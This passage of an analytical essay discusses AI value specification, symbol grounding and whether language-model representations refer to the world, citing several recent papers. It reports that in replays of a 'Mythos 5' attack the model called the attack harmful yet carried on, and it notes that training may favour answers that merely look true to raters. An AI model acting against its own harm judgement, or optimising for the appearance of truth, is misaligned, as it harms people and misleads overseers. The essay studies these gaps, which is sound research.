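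Another gap between Barnett's value function and the pointers problem lies in the input. The function required in the Arbital passage that Barnett quotes takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its value. GPT-4 takes a paragraph of text, and someone has already chosen what to mention in it. If the paragraph leaves out a massacre, a model that judges text perfectly could still approve of a world in which one happened. Language models have made it far easier to judge a described outcome, but they have done less to ensure that the description is complete and true.

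Recent evidence partly supports both sides. Barnett's restated claim fits most everyday use, and explicit orders do change models' behaviour. But in replays of Mythos 5's attack, the model usually called the attack harmful when asked and carried on regardless, which is close to what Yudkowsky and his colleagues describe. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) examines this gap between judgement and action more broadly. It tests four models on the same value conflicts, presented both as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks, and recommends evaluating what agents do over a whole task. Barnett's view would gain support if more capable models acted on their own judgements even where a grader rewarded something else. The reply to him would look stronger if models' judgements improved but the gap stayed the same size.

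Safety may also require less than either side assumes. The essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that safety depends mostly on whether an AI rejects options for "rogue behavior", and that the concepts behind the rejection need not resemble human ones. On this view, "never touch the vase" could rest on an odd concept of a vase, provided that it gives the right answer in every dangerous situation the robot actually meets. That is still a demanding requirement for a system that meets new situations every day.

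### Do a language model's vectors refer to anything?

A language model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers like CLIP's embeddings. The symbol grounding problem therefore arises for vectors as well as symbols, and philosophers disagree about whether any of these vectors is about a vase.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some of a language model's internal states can be about things in the world if they meet two conditions. The state must carry information about the thing, and training must have selected the state because it carried that information. The first condition is fairly easy to meet, since models learn from text that people write, and facts about the world shape what people write. People learn about quarks and ancient cities in a similarly indirect way. For the second condition, they point to fine-tuning. When developers train a model to give accurate answers, success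 depends on facts about the world, so training favours internal states that track those facts.

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a language model doesn't need a camera or a body to refer to things, and that having them isn't enough. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network that learns to predict the recordings. The network's words would be richly connected to sights and movements, but like a language model, it would have learned only from records of other people's contact with the world. In their 2026 restatement, they find robots that learn from the results of their own actions more interesting, because training selects some of the robots' internal states for helping to bring about a change in the world.

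Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it, because the models have no direct access to the world and reuse content that people have already grounded. For a given question, let P_human be the set of claims that a well-informed person could draw from reliable sources, and let P_AI be the set that a reader would take from the model's output. The model succeeds when P_AI is contained in P_human, and any claim in P_AI that falls outside P_human is a hallucination. Floridi and colleagues consider hallucinations intrinsic to the models' design.

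*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2026) objects to the argument from fine-tuning. A frog whose eye responds to shadows instead of flies goes hungry, so the flies themselves affect what is selected. A language model's success depends on human raters, and its connection to the world comes through theirs. This objection matters for setting goals because it leads back to the delusion box. If raters reward answers that look true to them, training may select a state that tracks how true an answer looks to raters. The two conditions would then make the state refer to that appearance of truth.

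In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) defends the intermediate position that language models may refer to things in a derivative way, inherited from human language. Some of the disagreement is about what "meaning" means. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the models' representations are meaningless if meaning is only reference, but may have meaning if it includes what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called sense, the way a term presents what it refers to.

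Experiments can show what a model's internal state tracks, though they can't settle what "meaning" should mean. Researchers have found that the vectors for places reflect their positions on a map, and the vectors for colour words reflect the similarities between colours. This is weaker evidence of reference than it seems, since *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that two models can share such a structure without being sensitive to the same property of their input. A better test would use questions on which most raters share a false belief. If the internal state for "true" follows the facts, that supports Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of fine-tuning, and if it follows the raters, that supports Cojocariu's.

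Even then, the concept may not match a human one. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that the contents of these models are partly or wholly "alien", because training rewards whatever distinctions help with prediction or control. A robot's nearest equivalent of "vase" might be "fragile-looking thing at shelf height", which would exclude a vase on the floor.

Researchers could look for such a concept by changing the robot's internal state and watching what it does. But *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) finds that models spread each concept over many internal features, and that changing one feature often affects several concepts, even under idealised conditions. If a robot changes course after a researcher adjusts its "vase" feature, the adjustment may also have changed which objects the robot treats as fragile or as shelves.
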